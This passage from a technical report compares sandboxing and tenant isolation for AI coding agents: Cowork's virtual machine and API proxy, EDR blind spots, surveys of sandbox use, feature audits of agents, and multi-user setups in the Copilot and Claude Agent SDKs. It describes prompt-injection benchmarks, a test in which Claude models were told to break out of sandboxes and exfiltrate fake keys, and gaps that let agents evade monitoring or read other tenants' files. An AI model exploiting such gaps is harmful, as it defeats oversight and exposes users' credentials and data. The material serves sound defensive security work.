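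Anthropic fixed this with a proxy in the guest that intercepts traffic to its API and passes on only requests that carry the session's own token, so requests with anyone else's key now fail. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data on the sender's behalf. Anthropic couldn't easily make the token check on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other program, and the information about which token belongs to the session is available only in the guest.

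A program that took over the guest's kernel might be able to get around a check inside the guest. The check still closes the gap for ordinary code, and the hypervisor's other limits don't depend on it.

Anthropic now thinks of each domain on the list as permission to use everything the domain offers, not just to connect to it. The fix works for only one domain, where Anthropic issues the tokens and knows which to expect. It doesn't help with other allowed services that anyone can join, such as file storage.

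### Monitoring software can't see in

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to monitor running programs and file activity for signs of an attack. When security teams evaluated Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't monitor what Cowork was doing. The boundary that isolates the agent's code also prevents EDR software from inspecting activity inside the virtual machine, so the whole machine appears as one opaque process.

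If Ben's Python program installed a malicious package, the EDR software would probably notice at most that the virtual machine had changed some files in the shared folder. With Claude Code, the package would run as a normal process on the host, where the same software could inspect it. An organisation that relies on EDR therefore trades some detection for containment. That may be worthwhile for code that never leaves the guest, but it is a poor trade if the attack uses an allowed connection, because the virtual machine doesn't stop the theft and the EDR software doesn't detect it.

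Administrators can collect event logs afterwards in the OpenTelemetry format, though Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. The earlier help page said that audit logs, data exports and the Compliance API (a service for retrieving records of what employees do with Claude) left out Cowork activity, but the current page says the Compliance API includes it. EDR software still can't inspect the guest, but moving the agent loop out of it may have helped a little, since file tools and local tool servers now run where that software can see them.

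### The cost of a machine on every desk

Anthropic's comparison of its products lists the overhead of Claude Code's sandbox as low and that of Cowork as a full virtual machine boot. The virtual machine also needs memory and disk space for a second operating system. One user, davidellett, complained on GitHub in *Claude Desktop spawns 1.8 GB Hyper-V VM on every launch* that the Windows app started a 1.8 GB virtual machine even when the user only wanted to chat. Willison (2026), in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*, reproduces an explanation from Anthropic's Felix Rieseberg that describes similar complaints. Users disliked the local virtual machine's disk use, battery drain and effect on performance, and that work stopped when they closed their laptops.

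A virtual machine also adds parts that can break. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* has instructions for Windows users to follow when the virtual machine service isn't running, or when the machine's disk image fails to download because Windows saves new content to a different drive. Users like Ben are the least able to fix either problem.

File sharing also needs its own software, because two kernels can't safely manage the same disk at once. Quicksand, for example, includes a small file server that speaks SMB, the protocol of Windows shared folders. According to Microsoft's *Under the hood*, QEMU starts this server for each connection, and the server opens no network port on the host. Every file that a guest opens in a shared folder has to go through software of this kind, which matters little for a few hundred invoices but can slow a software build that opens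 many thousands of files. Because the guest runs Linux, Cowork's commands can't use programs installed on the Mac or Windows host. The Scripps guide recommends Claude Code for people who need those programs.

Anthropic has responded to most of these drawbacks by moving the virtual machine to the cloud. Hale (2026) reported the new cloud option in July in *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web*. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, new tasks on individual plans have run only in the cloud since October 6. Companies with existing desktop installations can still run sessions locally until they adopt the version that merges Cowork with chat. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026) announced that version's general availability to large organisations.

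In a cloud session, the control loop and the code again run together in one sandbox, this time on Anthropic's servers. When a task needs one of Ben's files, the desktop app checks that the file is in a folder he has connected and sends a copy. His other files therefore still depend on this application-level check for protection, and it works only while the app is open.

Running the agent's code in the cloud also changes what data leaves the user's computer. The model always ran on remote servers, but when the virtual machine was local, Ben's Python program could read the invoices on his laptop and send the model only the totals. In the cloud, the invoices themselves have to go to Anthropic. Anthropic recommends Claude Code in the desktop app for individual users who want new tasks to stay on their own computers. But Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and its manual mode relies on the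 user being able to read shell commands.

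## How many developers and products use a sandbox

Cowork and Codex isolate commands by default, Claude Code does so only if someone turns on its sandbox, and several other agents have no sandbox. The number of developers who work inside a sandbox therefore depends on both what the products include and what people install or turn on.

As more developers use AI agents, more of them face the choice of whether to sandbox them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites Stack Overflow surveys in which 31% of developers used AI agents in 2025 and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

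### A survey of 80 people

The estimate that fewer than 40% of coding agent users run a sandbox comes from Prasakis, who built the microVM sandbox SideKernel as a course project at Georgia Tech. Prasakis sent an online form to professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich, and Georgia Tech forums and Slack channels. Of the 80 people who answered, 68 used coding agents. Of those, 26 (38%) were using an isolation environment, 7 had stopped using one, and 35 had never used one.

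Prasakis calls the results anecdotal signals and doesn't generalise from them. Even a random sample of 68 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and this was a convenience sample. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, so Prasakis thinks the true share is probably much lower.

The wording of the question may have had the opposite effect. When current users named their tools, 12 chose Docker Sandboxes, nine a full virtual machine, seven a tool called nono and two a separate computer. None of the published answers named an agent's built-in sandbox, although 26 respondents used Codex. Seven of the people who had "never" used isolation said their agent's built-in sandbox was enough. Counting them as sandbox users would raise the share to 33 of 68, or 49%. But 59 of the 68 used Claude Code, so some of those seven may have been relying on a sandbox that was off.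 The 38% best describes the share of this group who had set up isolation separately from their agent.

### Why people go without one

Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it, 11 didn't know of any good options, nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort, and only four had looked into it and found it too difficult. Respondents could give several reasons. Of the seven people who had stopped using a sandbox, six said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

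The 33 current and former users named these obstacles most often:

| Obstacle | People |
|---|---|
| Setting up tools, logins and shell settings again | 8 |
| Getting ports, localhost or other networking to work | 8 |
| Sharing files with the host | 7 |
| Managing several sandboxes | 5 |
| Installing the sandbox | 5 |
| Slowness | 4 |

The top three difficulties result directly from isolation. A virtual machine starts without Ana's logins and tools, and her tests can't reach the development database on her laptop until she sets up a connection. Still, nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

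Developers seem to want limits on their agents. Wu and colleagues asked 203 agent users what would make them grant more autonomy, and in more than half of the responses, users asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. These answers may overstate how many would use a sandbox, since setting one up takes time.

Fear of attacks may not be enough to change that. In the same survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved some type of agent action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than others. Perhaps heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more quickly. The sample also has problems. Wu and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn and the paid survey site Prolific, and kept only 203 of 583 submissions, mainly because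 many people had finished too fast to have answered carefully.

### Isolation in eleven agents

Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven agents to find out what the products themselves include. They chose one agent from each of four model developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral) and seven open-source projects, aiming for variety in design, maturity and market position. They used a March 2026 copy of Claude Code's source and July releases of nearly all the others.

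| Agent | Approximate lines of code | Isolation for commands |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1.1 million | Built in on Linux, macOS and Windows |
| Gemini CLI | Over 600,000 | Built in on Linux, macOS and Windows |
| Claude Code | 500,000 or more | Built in, but off by default |
| OpenHands | 80,000–110,000 | Containers or remote machines |
| Hermes | 642,000 | None locally, but users can choose a container or remote machine |
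| Mini-SWE-Agent | 5,000 | Users can choose Docker, Singularity or Bubblewrap |
| OpenCode | 578,000 | None, only permission rules |
| OpenClaw | 500,000 or more | None, only permission rules |
| Mistral Vibe | 20,000–40,000 | None, only permission rules |
| Aider | 20,000–40,000 | None, only optional confirmation |
| Pi | 80,000–110,000 | None, though users can add it through extensions |

Barbaste and colleagues concluded that having a sandbox is a choice and not a consequence of an agent's size. They had wondered whether agents tend to acquire sandboxes as they grow, because the two largest of the eight agents in an earlier edition were also the two with sandboxes for all three operating systems. They then added Hermes and OpenCode, which are both very large and have no operating system isolation of their own.

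Two counterexamples show that a large codebase doesn't guarantee a sandbox, but eleven hand-picked agents are too few to rule out that larger codebases are more likely to have one. The developer's money may matter more than the codebase's size, because the three agents with built-in operating system limits all come from large AI companies. Writing a sandbox for several operating systems takes thousands of lines of code and continuing maintenance. Calling an existing tool takes much less work, which is how Mini-SWE-Agent can offer containers in a codebase about 200 times smaller than Codex's.

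The agents without isolation use other checks. Hermes refuses twelve kinds of catastrophic command, such as erasing a disk, even when the user has turned approvals off. OpenCode analyses the structure of each command and asks before touching files outside the project, but by default it allows almost everything inside. Its code uses the word "sandbox" for a git worktree, which doesn't restrict what a command can access. Someone relying on product descriptions could easily miscount how many agents have a sandbox.

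Pi's developers deliberately left out a sandbox. They argue that a partial one inside the agent program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". The survey respondents who trusted their built-in sandbox suggest that this worry is reasonable. The argument is about limits that the agent program enforces on itself, so it applies less to Codex, where the kernel enforces the limits on each command. Omitting the sandbox also leaves Pi's users to find and configure isolation themselves, and most of the people in Prasakis's survey who had never used isolation had never thought of using it.

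### Forty agents and their defaults

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covered more products in less depth. It checked 40 coding agents, 27 of them open source, for ten security mechanisms. These included network isolation and path restrictions, but also mechanisms that have little to do with sandboxes, such as audit logs. Three language models and two researchers independently rated all 400 combinations of agent and mechanism, using documentation and any available source code. They confirmed that the mechanism existed in 205 cases and was absent in 83, and could not settle the other 112.

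Of the 205 confirmed mechanisms, 109 are off until the user turns them on. But these include 26 modes that approve actions automatically, which are safer left off, and 30 read-only modes, which would stop an agent from doing most of its work. Outside those two categories, 53 of 144 mechanisms are off by default.

The unsettled cases are a problem for anyone choosing a product. They make up 53% of the combinations for closed-source agents, compared with 16% for open-source ones. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Google ended consumer service for the open-source Gemini CLI in June and replaced it with the closed-source Antigravity CLI.

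### Sandboxes that users add themselves

People whose agent has no sandbox, or who want a stronger one, can install a separate product. Prasakis listed 21 such products besides SideKernel and looked for those that run locally on a Mac, use a microVM and offer an interactive shell. Five qualified, but one of them, VibeBox, did not work on either of two Macs.

Prasakis then scored SideKernel and the remaining four products on 23 yes-or-no tests derived from the three main groups of obstacles in the survey. The tests included whether a user could open a network port without restarting the sandbox and whether installed packages survived a restart. A product passed a test if it had a documented, built-in way to do the task, however awkward.

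| Product | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Setup (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Prasakis built SideKernel, one of the products surveyed, and also designed the survey, chose the tests and did the scoring. Prasakis fixed the pass criteria in advance and published them, which makes the individual results easy to check but doesn't remove the bias in the choice of tests. For example, SideKernel was the only product to pass the two tests on copying and pasting between the Mac and a Claude session, and a different developer might not have included both.

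The total also gives every test equal weight, so pasting an image into a session counts as much as limiting network access to chosen domains. The four other products can limit access this way, but SideKernel can only block all outside traffic except to Anthropic's API. A developer worried about stolen credentials would probably care more about domain limits than about pasting images.

The tests also don't measure how well the products resist attack, and making a sandbox easier to use can make it less secure. SideKernel automatically makes any port that opens inside the sandbox available on the Mac, which removes one of the most common complaints. Prasakis acknowledges that a malicious agent could use this to expose a harmful service to the host. Nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security yet.

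Prasakis left out products that share the host's kernel. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents*, a comparison by Kudelski Security (Amiet, 2026), covers two microVM products, Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox, and two products that apply limits through the host's kernel, nono and OpenShell. Docker Sandboxes and nono were two of the three most common choices in Prasakis's survey.

The two kernel-based tools, nono and OpenShell, have much in common with Sandlock. According to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), nono's limits last for the life of the process, and a newer feature gives each tool call its own narrower permissions. Nono doesn't yet run natively on Windows, so Windows users need Windows Subsystem for Linux. NVIDIA describes its OpenShell as combining Landlock and seccomp with a network policy that blocks every outside connection the user hasn't declared.

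How much protection such tools give depends heavily on their settings, as a September test by TNG Technology Consulting illustrates. In *AI Insight #5*, TNG set up a dummy project with fake secrets and told Claude models to break out of four sandboxes: Claude Code's built-in sandbox, nono and two of TNG's own products. TNG bypassed approval prompts in all four tests. No sandbox blocked all six kinds of action tried, but TNG judged each one better than no sandbox.

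Claude Code's sandbox blocked writes outside the project, but the agent could read the fake keys and send them out, which the default settings allow when a user bypasses permissions. On Linux, nono couldn't hide a single file inside a directory it had opened to the agent. Sandlock has the same limitation because both rely on Landlock. The agent could delete the whole filesystem of TNG's container, which TNG counted as a weakness. But the host was unharmed, which is close to what a container is for when someone runs untrusted code. TNG also evaluated two of its own products, so its favourable account of them needs the same caution as SideKernel's score.

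### Attacks with the limits on and off

Zhu and colleagues partly measured how much harm a sandbox prevents by running the same coding tasks with a security setting on and then off. Surveys and feature lists can't measure this. The study used 23 tasks and six agents, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, all running GLM-5.2. Each task contained an attack, such as a maintenance document that presented deleting data as a routine step. Automatic checks recorded which harmful effects occurred and which parts of the legitimate task the agent completed.

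Network isolation cut the share of attack effects that succeeded from 57.1% to 0.8%, but it also lowered task completion by 24.5 percentage points, almost entirely because some tasks required network access. Results of checks on local code barely changed. Restricting which paths the agent could use lowered attack success by 48.1 points with practically no loss of completed work. This supports the workspace boundary as a default, because agents in these tasks rarely had a good reason to leave the permitted directories. Some of the agents may enforce path limits in their own code and not through the kernel, so the 48.1-point reduction may not come entirely from operating system sandboxes.

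Lists of forbidden commands also did well, cutting attack success by 40.4 points, although Rashidi's sources describe such lists as fragile. The benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance, which probably explains much of the difference. Even so, Zhu and colleagues found that permitted commands sometimes left another route open.

The researchers planted an attack in every task, so these percentages apply only to agents that have encountered an attack. Nobody has published how often this happens in developers' ordinary work, or compared losses among similar developers with and without a sandbox. The 290 incident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected can't provide this data, because people rarely file a report when a sandbox blocks a script without interrupting the tests.

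## GitHub Copilot SDK: separate or shared instances for many users

The sandboxes described so far mostly protect one person's computer from that person's own agent. When a company puts an agent on a server for many people, the users also need protection from one another. Suppose the shop does this, and Ana and Ben both log in through a web page. Ana's copy of the code is in `/srv/work/ana`, and Ben's invoices and the payroll are in `/srv/work/ben`. Neither Ana nor a script in one of her packages should be able to read the payroll.

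The GitHub Copilot SDK is a software library that gives an application the agent behind GitHub Copilot, including its planning, file edits and tool calls. GitHub's June announcement, *Copilot SDK is now generally available* (2026), mentions internal developer tools and customer-facing features that people had built with preview versions. In November the library became the Microsoft Copilot SDK, according to *Introducing the Microsoft Copilot SDK 2.0* (Nikoletich and Sanderson, 2026). The library usually passes requests to a separate agent program, whose default settings suit a developer working alone on their own machine.

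### What a login page leaves unprotected

When Ben logs in, the web application identifies him. It then passes his message to the agent, the model generates a command, and the agent program runs it. The kernel checks permissions using only the system account that the agent program runs under, such as `agent`, and not Ben's web login. Every command the program starts runs under that same account.

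The `agent` account needs access to both work directories because it runs commands for both people. A command it runs for Ana can therefore open the payroll. This could happen by accident, for example if Ana asks for last month's costs and the model searches the whole disk for spreadsheets. A malicious script in one of her packages could also open it.

On Ana's laptop, the kernel would at least stop such a script from accessing other people's files. The server lacks that protection too, because one account holds everybody's files.

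### Three ways to arrange users

GitHub's *Scaling and multi-tenancy* describes three arrangements. In the first, each user has their own instance, a running copy of the agent program with its own process and local files. In the second, all users share one instance but have separate sessions, or conversations. In the third, a team shares a single session.

| | One instance per user | Shared instance, separate sessions | One session for a team |
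|---|---|---|---|
| Process | One per user | One for everybody | One for everybody |
| Files | Depends on the account, container or sandbox around each process | Shared, if the agent's tools can reach the server's files | Shared |
| Credentials | Each user's own token | A service token, or each user's token attached to their sessions | Usually a service token |
| History | Separate, if each instance has its own state directory | One folder per session in a common directory | One history that every member can read |
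| Cost | High | Low | Low, but access needs locking |
| GitHub's intended use | Services for separate customers, and regulated data | Internal tools with trusted users | Team chat, code review and pair programming |

GitHub labels the isolation in these arrangements "complete", "logical" and "shared". Its separate guide to multi-user servers includes the first two arrangements, but its third is a hybrid that sends heavy work to cloud sessions and runs light work locally.

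### One instance per user

In GitHub's sample code for the first arrangement, the application starts a separate agent process for each user, with its own network port, memory and token. If one user's instance crashes, the others keep working, and a bug that confuses two conversations inside one process can't mix one user's conversations with another's. GitHub recommends this arrangement when customers' data must stay separate or a service has to meet requirements such as HIPAA, the US law on health records.

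Separate processes don't by themselves provide "complete" isolation. The sample leaves the developer to write the function that starts each process, so the developer decides which account, directories and limits each process gets. If that function starts both instances under `agent`, both have that account's permissions. Ana's script can then open the payroll, as it could with a single process. On Linux it can normally also read the environment variables that Ben's instance started with, which may include his token, and it can shut his instance down.

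The developer can separate the files in several ways:

- **Accounts.** Ana's instance runs as `agent-ana` and Ben's as `agent-ben`, and each work directory is closed to the other account.
- **Containers.** Each instance runs in a container that includes only its own user's directory.
- **Sandbox rules.** The developer uses Landlock or a similar tool to limit each instance to its user's directory before it starts work.

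Any of these would keep the script away from the payroll if the rules also cover temporary files and saved conversations. All three rely on the server's kernel, so a service whose customers might attack one another has reason to give each customer a separate virtual machine.

Programs on the same machine can also normally connect to one another's local ports, even when they run under separate accounts. In its guide to backend services, GitHub lists the lack of built-in authentication between the library and the agent process as a limitation, and tells developers to secure the network path. Without a further check, the script in Ana's package could send requests to Ben's instance, which has permission to read the payroll.

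Containers with separate networks would prevent this. So would the library's default setup, which uses no port because the library starts the agent program itself and communicates with it through standard input and output. The documentation GitHub (2026) published with the November 18 release of the Python package also lists an optional connection token for network connections, but earlier samples don't use the token.

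Shared storage can also undo the separation between users. GitHub's example for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, connects three copies of the agent program to one volume of saved sessions. Any copy can then resume any conversation, which is useful when one machine fails. But if a developer gave Ana and Ben separate containers and connected both to that volume, each container could read both users' histories, so each should have access only to its own user's sessions.

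### A session identifier is not a filesystem boundary

In the second arrangement, the application gives every session an identifier, such as `ben-payroll-1706932800`, which the agent program uses to find the right conversation. GitHub's *Session resume and persistence* explains that each resumable session has a folder named after its identifier under `~/.copilot/session-state/`. The folder contains the messages, the results of tool calls, the agent's plan and any files the agent created for the session. The agent program doesn't save API keys for model providers there, so the application has to supply them again when it resumes the session.

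The identifier separates the conversations in normal use. When Ana sends a message, the agent program loads her history, and the model receives nothing from Ben's.

But a shell command doesn't use the identifier. When the script in Ana's package opens a file, it gives the kernel a path, and the kernel checks whether the `agent` account has permission to open it. The account has permission to open the payroll file and the folder with Ben's saved session, which could contain payroll figures that a tool returned last week. Moving the original payroll file somewhere safer would leave any copies in that folder readable.

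Giving each session its own working directory doesn't solve this either, because a working directory alone doesn't confine a process.

GitHub acknowledges in its guide to multi-user servers that all sessions in a process share the host's filesystem whenever the agent has tools that can reach it. The guide lists saved state as separate for each session, along with the GitHub identity if the application supplies a token for each session.

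### The default mode and the "empty" mode

For this reason GitHub warns developers not to use the library's default mode, `copilot-cli`, on shared servers. In this mode the agent behaves like Copilot's command-line program, with all the built-in tools, including a shell. It also loads plugins, custom agents and instruction files from the machine, so the settings of whoever set up the server can affect every user's sessions.

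The default mode can also weaken the separation between conversations. According to GitHub's Python documentation, it turns on a store that lets the agent search across sessions. If Ana runs the agent on her own computer, this helps it find something she discussed last month, but on a shared instance the search could bring up Ben's conversations unless something else filters the results.

The library gained an alternative in May 2026. SteveSandersonMS (2026), in *Multitenancy hardening*, describes the default as "unsafe for a multi-tenant app" and adds a mode called `empty`, which makes several changes:

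- A session starts with no tools, and the application has to list the ones it wants.
- The agent ignores plugins, custom agents and instruction files on the server.
- The agent can't use the system's keychain, and sign-in tokens for tool servers stay in memory.
- The library removes details such as the operating system and working directory from the instructions it gives the model.
- The application has to choose where to store session data, so that it doesn't end up in the shared default directory by mistake.

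The search across sessions is also off in this mode, as is the agent's long-term memory.

Suppose the shop's developer uses `empty` mode and gives Ben's sessions one tool, which adds up invoices. The tool is a function in the web application that uses Ben's login to open only his invoices. Ana's sessions get a tool that looks up orders. If Ana asks for the payroll, or an order contains hidden instructions to fetch it, the model has no tool that can open the file.

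The application can also allow a group of built-in tools called `Isolated`. *GitHub Copilot SDK Deep Dive* (2026), a developer's guide to the two modes, describes these as sandboxed file tools without shell access and as a typical starting point for services with outside users. But Ana wants an agent that runs the shop's tests, so the developer has to add a shell or an equivalent tool. The session can then run arbitrary commands with access to everything the `agent` account can reach, and `empty` mode no longer keeps Ana's work away from Ben's files. The mode therefore suits a support assistant or an order lookup much better than a coding agent.

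The protection also depends on the application's code and the library. A custom tool runs with the application's access, so a mistake in how it checks a path could expose the payroll. A mistake of this kind in the Model Context Protocol's filesystem server exposed other files.

In the version that SteveSandersonMS introduced, the library translated the mode into individual settings and did not send the mode itself to the agent program. It sent some of these settings only after creating the session. During development, an automated code review found that if this second step failed, a session could stay open without all of the safer settings. The developers changed the library to try to close the session when that happens. Each application sets its own mode, so two applications connected to the same agent process can use different modes, and one that doesn't request `empty` gets the default.

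It is easy to omit `empty` mode by mistake. In its guide to backend services, GitHub tells developers of multi-user servers to use it, and the basic TypeScript sample does, but the matching samples in Python, Go, C# and Java leave it out. The Python sample also approves every permission request automatically, so a developer who copied it for a shared server would give all users the default tools, and nobody would check what the agent did with them.

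### Checking who owns a session

Even without a shell, Ana might get Ben's conversation if the application doesn't check her request properly. Her browser usually sends a session identifier with each message, and she can change that identifier. The agent program resumes whichever session the application specifies. Identifiers that contain a name and a time are convenient for administrators, but other users may be able to guess them.

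GitHub advises developers to record each session's owner in the application's database and check it before resuming, deleting or otherwise referring to the session. The web server sample in GitHub's backend guide does not do this. It immediately tries to resume whichever session the user's request identifies. Applications should also check ownership when listing past conversations, because the SDK's function for listing sessions can filter by repository but has no documented filter for owner.

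The ownership check in GitHub's scaling guide takes the text before the first hyphen in the session identifier as the owner's username. If the shop hired someone with the username `ana-maria`, the check would treat her sessions as belonging to `ana`, so Ana could open them and Ana-Maria could not. The filesystem server's check failed in a similar way when it confused `/home/ana/shop` with `/home/ana/shop-archive`. Looking up the owner in a database avoids the problem because the application never has to interpret the identifier.

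### Tokens, state directories and timeouts

The simplest way to connect a shared instance to GitHub is to give the whole process one service token, so every request has the same rights. If the service account can read all of the company's code, a user can ask the agent about a private project that GitHub would not let them open.

The application can instead attach each user's token to their sessions. GitHub recommends this for requests that should run as the user, and it then applies that user's quotas, Copilot access and content exclusion rules. GitHub's comparison of the three arrangements lists only a service token for shared instances, but its guides to multi-user servers and backend services both show per-user tokens.

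Tokens expire, so the Python library can request a new one from the application when a session needs it. Creating or resuming a session fails if the application can't supply a valid token, and the library doesn't fall back on the server's own login. GitHub's sample for creating a separate client for each user also turns off this fallback. If it were left on, a user's requests could run with the access of the person who set up the server.

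A per-user token limits what the agent can do on GitHub. It doesn't restrict access to local files, because the kernel doesn't use it to decide whether a command can open a file. Shell commands may also be able to read a service token stored in the agent program's environment variables.

Each instance can have its own state directory for saved sessions, settings and credentials. This prevents instances from accidentally mixing their records, but it doesn't stop a process from deliberately reading another instance's directory if both use the same account.

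The `baseDirectory` setting works only when the library starts the agent program. If the application connects to a program that is already running, the library ignores the setting, and the developer has to configure the program directly. GitHub's guide lists using the setting in this case as a common mistake, although several of the guide's samples set a directory while connecting to a running program. With a shared instance, the application can also store session files itself and keep each tenant's files in a separate place.

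**Timeouts.** A server that keeps every conversation open eventually runs short of memory. GitHub's guides are inconsistent about whether the agent program closes inactive sessions to prevent this. The scaling and backend services guides list a 30-minute limit, but according to the persistence guide, there is no limit by default. The developer MackinnonBuck explains the difference in a proposed change to the library, which replaces a fixed limit with an adjustable one that is off by default. GitHub suggests 15 to 30 minutes for chat services. Sessions with a running command or background agent don't time out.

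GitHub explains that disconnecting from a session frees the memory but leaves the history on disk so that the user can return, and that only deleting the session removes the data. If Ben asks the shop to remove his payroll conversation, the application has to delete that session explicitly.

### One session for a team

In the third arrangement, Ana and Ben might share one session to work out how the shop's software should export sales to the accounts. Both can follow the discussion and correct the agent. Because the session is meant to be shared, the agent program doesn't hide one member's messages from another. If Ben pastes in a few payroll lines to test the export, Ana can read them. Anyone who joins later can probably ask the agent about them too, because the figures are part of the history it works from.

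The application has to decide who may join a shared session and whose credentials the session uses. If it uses one member's token, the others can act on GitHub with that member's access. A service token with narrow rights is usually better, because members then know in advance what the session can change.

Approvals also become less clear. Since June, different client programs have been able to contribute tools and permissions to the same session. According to GitHub's Python documentation, one client can decline to answer a permission request so that another can answer it. Ben might ask for a database change and Ana might approve it, each assuming the other had thought about the consequences. The application should show who made the request and let only suitable members approve it.

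Two people may also send messages to the same session at once. GitHub says the result is undefined and tells developers to add a lock, which lets in one request at a time. The sample locks in its guides expire after 300 seconds. A long test run can outlast the lock, and a second request could start while the first is still running. The application can avoid this by renewing the lock until the agent finishes.

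A lock on the session doesn't protect the project's files either. If Ana also has a private session that edits the same code, the two sessions can overwrite each other's changes. Giving each session its own working copy, such as a git worktree, prevents most of these conflicts.

### When sharing is worth it

A separate instance for each user takes up memory even when most users are idle, and a separate container adds a delay before the first reply. GitHub's guides rate this memory use and delay only as high or low, so a company has to measure them for its own service.

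Nikoletich and Sanderson report that Microsoft ran into both problems with its own products. Every session used a container whether it needed one or not, so users waited for the container to start and costs rose with the number of sessions. Version 2.0 of the SDK is no longer designed as if the agent program controlled the whole machine, and one program can serve many sessions. Even so, most teams at Microsoft give every session its own sandbox, and the announcement calls a hard container boundary essential for agents that compile code, run untrusted scripts or need a custom set of software. Ana's agent meets at least one of these conditions whenever it runs a test suite with downloaded packages.

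GitHub's scaling guide recommends a shared instance for internal tools with trusted users. A trusted user like Ana probably won't try to steal Ben's conversations, but she could still install a package without knowing that it reads every file the `agent` account can open. Trusting the users is therefore enough reason to share an instance only if the agent can't run arbitrary code, or if everyone is already allowed to see all the files and credentials it can reach.

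Where those files do need to stay separate, a shared instance is reasonable under these conditions:

- The sessions use `empty` mode and have no shell or general file tools, or else each command runs in a sandbox that contains only its user's files.
- Every custom tool checks which user it is working for.
- The application checks a session's owner on every request.
- Each session uses its own user's token, or a service token with no more access than every user should have.

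The shop can use both arrangements. Ben's invoice questions need only one narrow tool, so his sessions can run in a shared instance and start quickly. When Ana asks for a bug fix, the application can start a container that holds only her code and a token limited to that project. If a package in her test suite searches the disk for spreadsheets, it won't find the payroll.

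## Claude Agent SDK: keeping tenants' files and credentials apart

The Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's counterpart to the Copilot SDK, is a library that gives an application the agent behind Claude Code. It starts a separate process for every session, so the shop would not have to choose between one agent process and many. The shop would still have to keep its tenants, Ana and Ben, apart. A tenant is a user or organisation whose data the service must keep from its other users.

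### One subprocess per session

When the web application calls the SDK's `query()` function, the SDK starts the `claude` program as a subprocess and communicates with it through standard input and output. Each simultaneous session has its own subprocess. According to Anthropic's *Hosting the Agent SDK*, each subprocess has its own shell, working directory and transcript. The transcript is a file that records the conversation and tool results. The subprocesses don't listen on any network port, so a script in Ana's package can't use one to send requests to Ben's agent.

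However, the subprocesses normally all run under the application's system account, `agent`, and use that account's home directory. By default they also inherit the application's working directory. Unless the developer changes these defaults, Ana's and Ben's sessions work in the same folder, load the same settings and save their transcripts under the same `~/.claude` directory.

### How one tenant's context reaches another

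Anthropic warns that in a shared container, settings and memory files can leak one tenant's context into another's session. The table lists the main ways this can happen and the setting that prevents each one.

| What sessions can share | Default location | Setting that separates tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Settings, including hooks | `~/.claude` and `.claude` in the working directory | `settingSources: []` |
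| Instruction files | `~/.claude`, the working directory and every directory above it | `settingSources: []` |
| Automatic memory | `~/.claude/projects/<project>/memory/` | `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_AUTO_MEMORY=1` |
| Global configuration | `~/.claude.json` | A separate `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` for each tenant |
| Transcripts | `~/.claude/projects/` | A separate `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` for each tenant |

Settings are the most dangerous route because the SDK runs any hooks in the settings it loads. If Ana and Ben share a working directory, a script in Ana's package could add a hook to the project's settings, and Ben's next session would run it.

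`CLAUDE.md` files give the model project conventions and other guidance. Separate working directories don't fully keep tenants' instructions apart, because the SDK also loads these files from every parent directory, as Anthropic's *Use Claude Code features in the SDK* explains. Sessions in `/srv/work/ana` and `/srv/work/ben` would both load `/srv/work/CLAUDE.md`. This is convenient for company-wide instructions, but if the `agent` account can write to `/srv/work`, one tenant's session can leave instructions for the other's.

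Automatic memory consists of notes that Claude writes for later sessions, covering things such as a user's role, corrections and project deadlines. The start of the memory index, up to 200 lines or 25 KB, loads with every new conversation. The memory's location depends on the git repository, so all worktrees of a repository share one memory. Giving each employee a worktree is a good way to stop their edits from colliding, but under one system account they still share a memory. If Ben tells Claude about a planned pay cut while working on the payroll export, Claude might save it in a note that Ana's agent reads the next morning. An empty `settingSources` list doesn't turn this memory off.

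In Python, the developer could combine the settings for Ana like this:

```python
ClaudeAgentOptions(
    cwd="/srv/work/ana",
    setting_sources=[],
    env={
        "CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR": "/srv/claude/ana",
        "CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_AUTO_MEMORY": "1",
    },
)
```

With the empty list, Ana's agent no longer loads the project's own instructions, such as how to run the tests, so the application has to supply them in the system prompt. The list can also remove protection. Anthropic says that since version 2.1.246, Claude Code has ignored the sandbox's file rules in any settings source that the application excludes. If a developer had blocked access to the payroll with a rule in `~/.claude/settings.json`, following the advice on separating tenants would disable that rule.

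Managed settings still load, so they are a better place for rules that should apply to everyone on the server. An organisation can also distribute settings from Anthropic's servers. Anthropic notes that these arrive when the process logs in with the organisation's credential, so giving a tenant a separate filesystem doesn't remove them.

### Private directories need an enforced boundary

Anthropic tells developers to give each tenant directories that no other tenant can read. The options above set the directories but don't make them private, because both subprocesses run as the user `agent`. As with a shared Copilot instance, a shell command in Ana's session can open the payroll and Ben's saved transcripts. Transcripts are plain text, protected only by the operating system's file permissions, and most are kept for 30 days by default.

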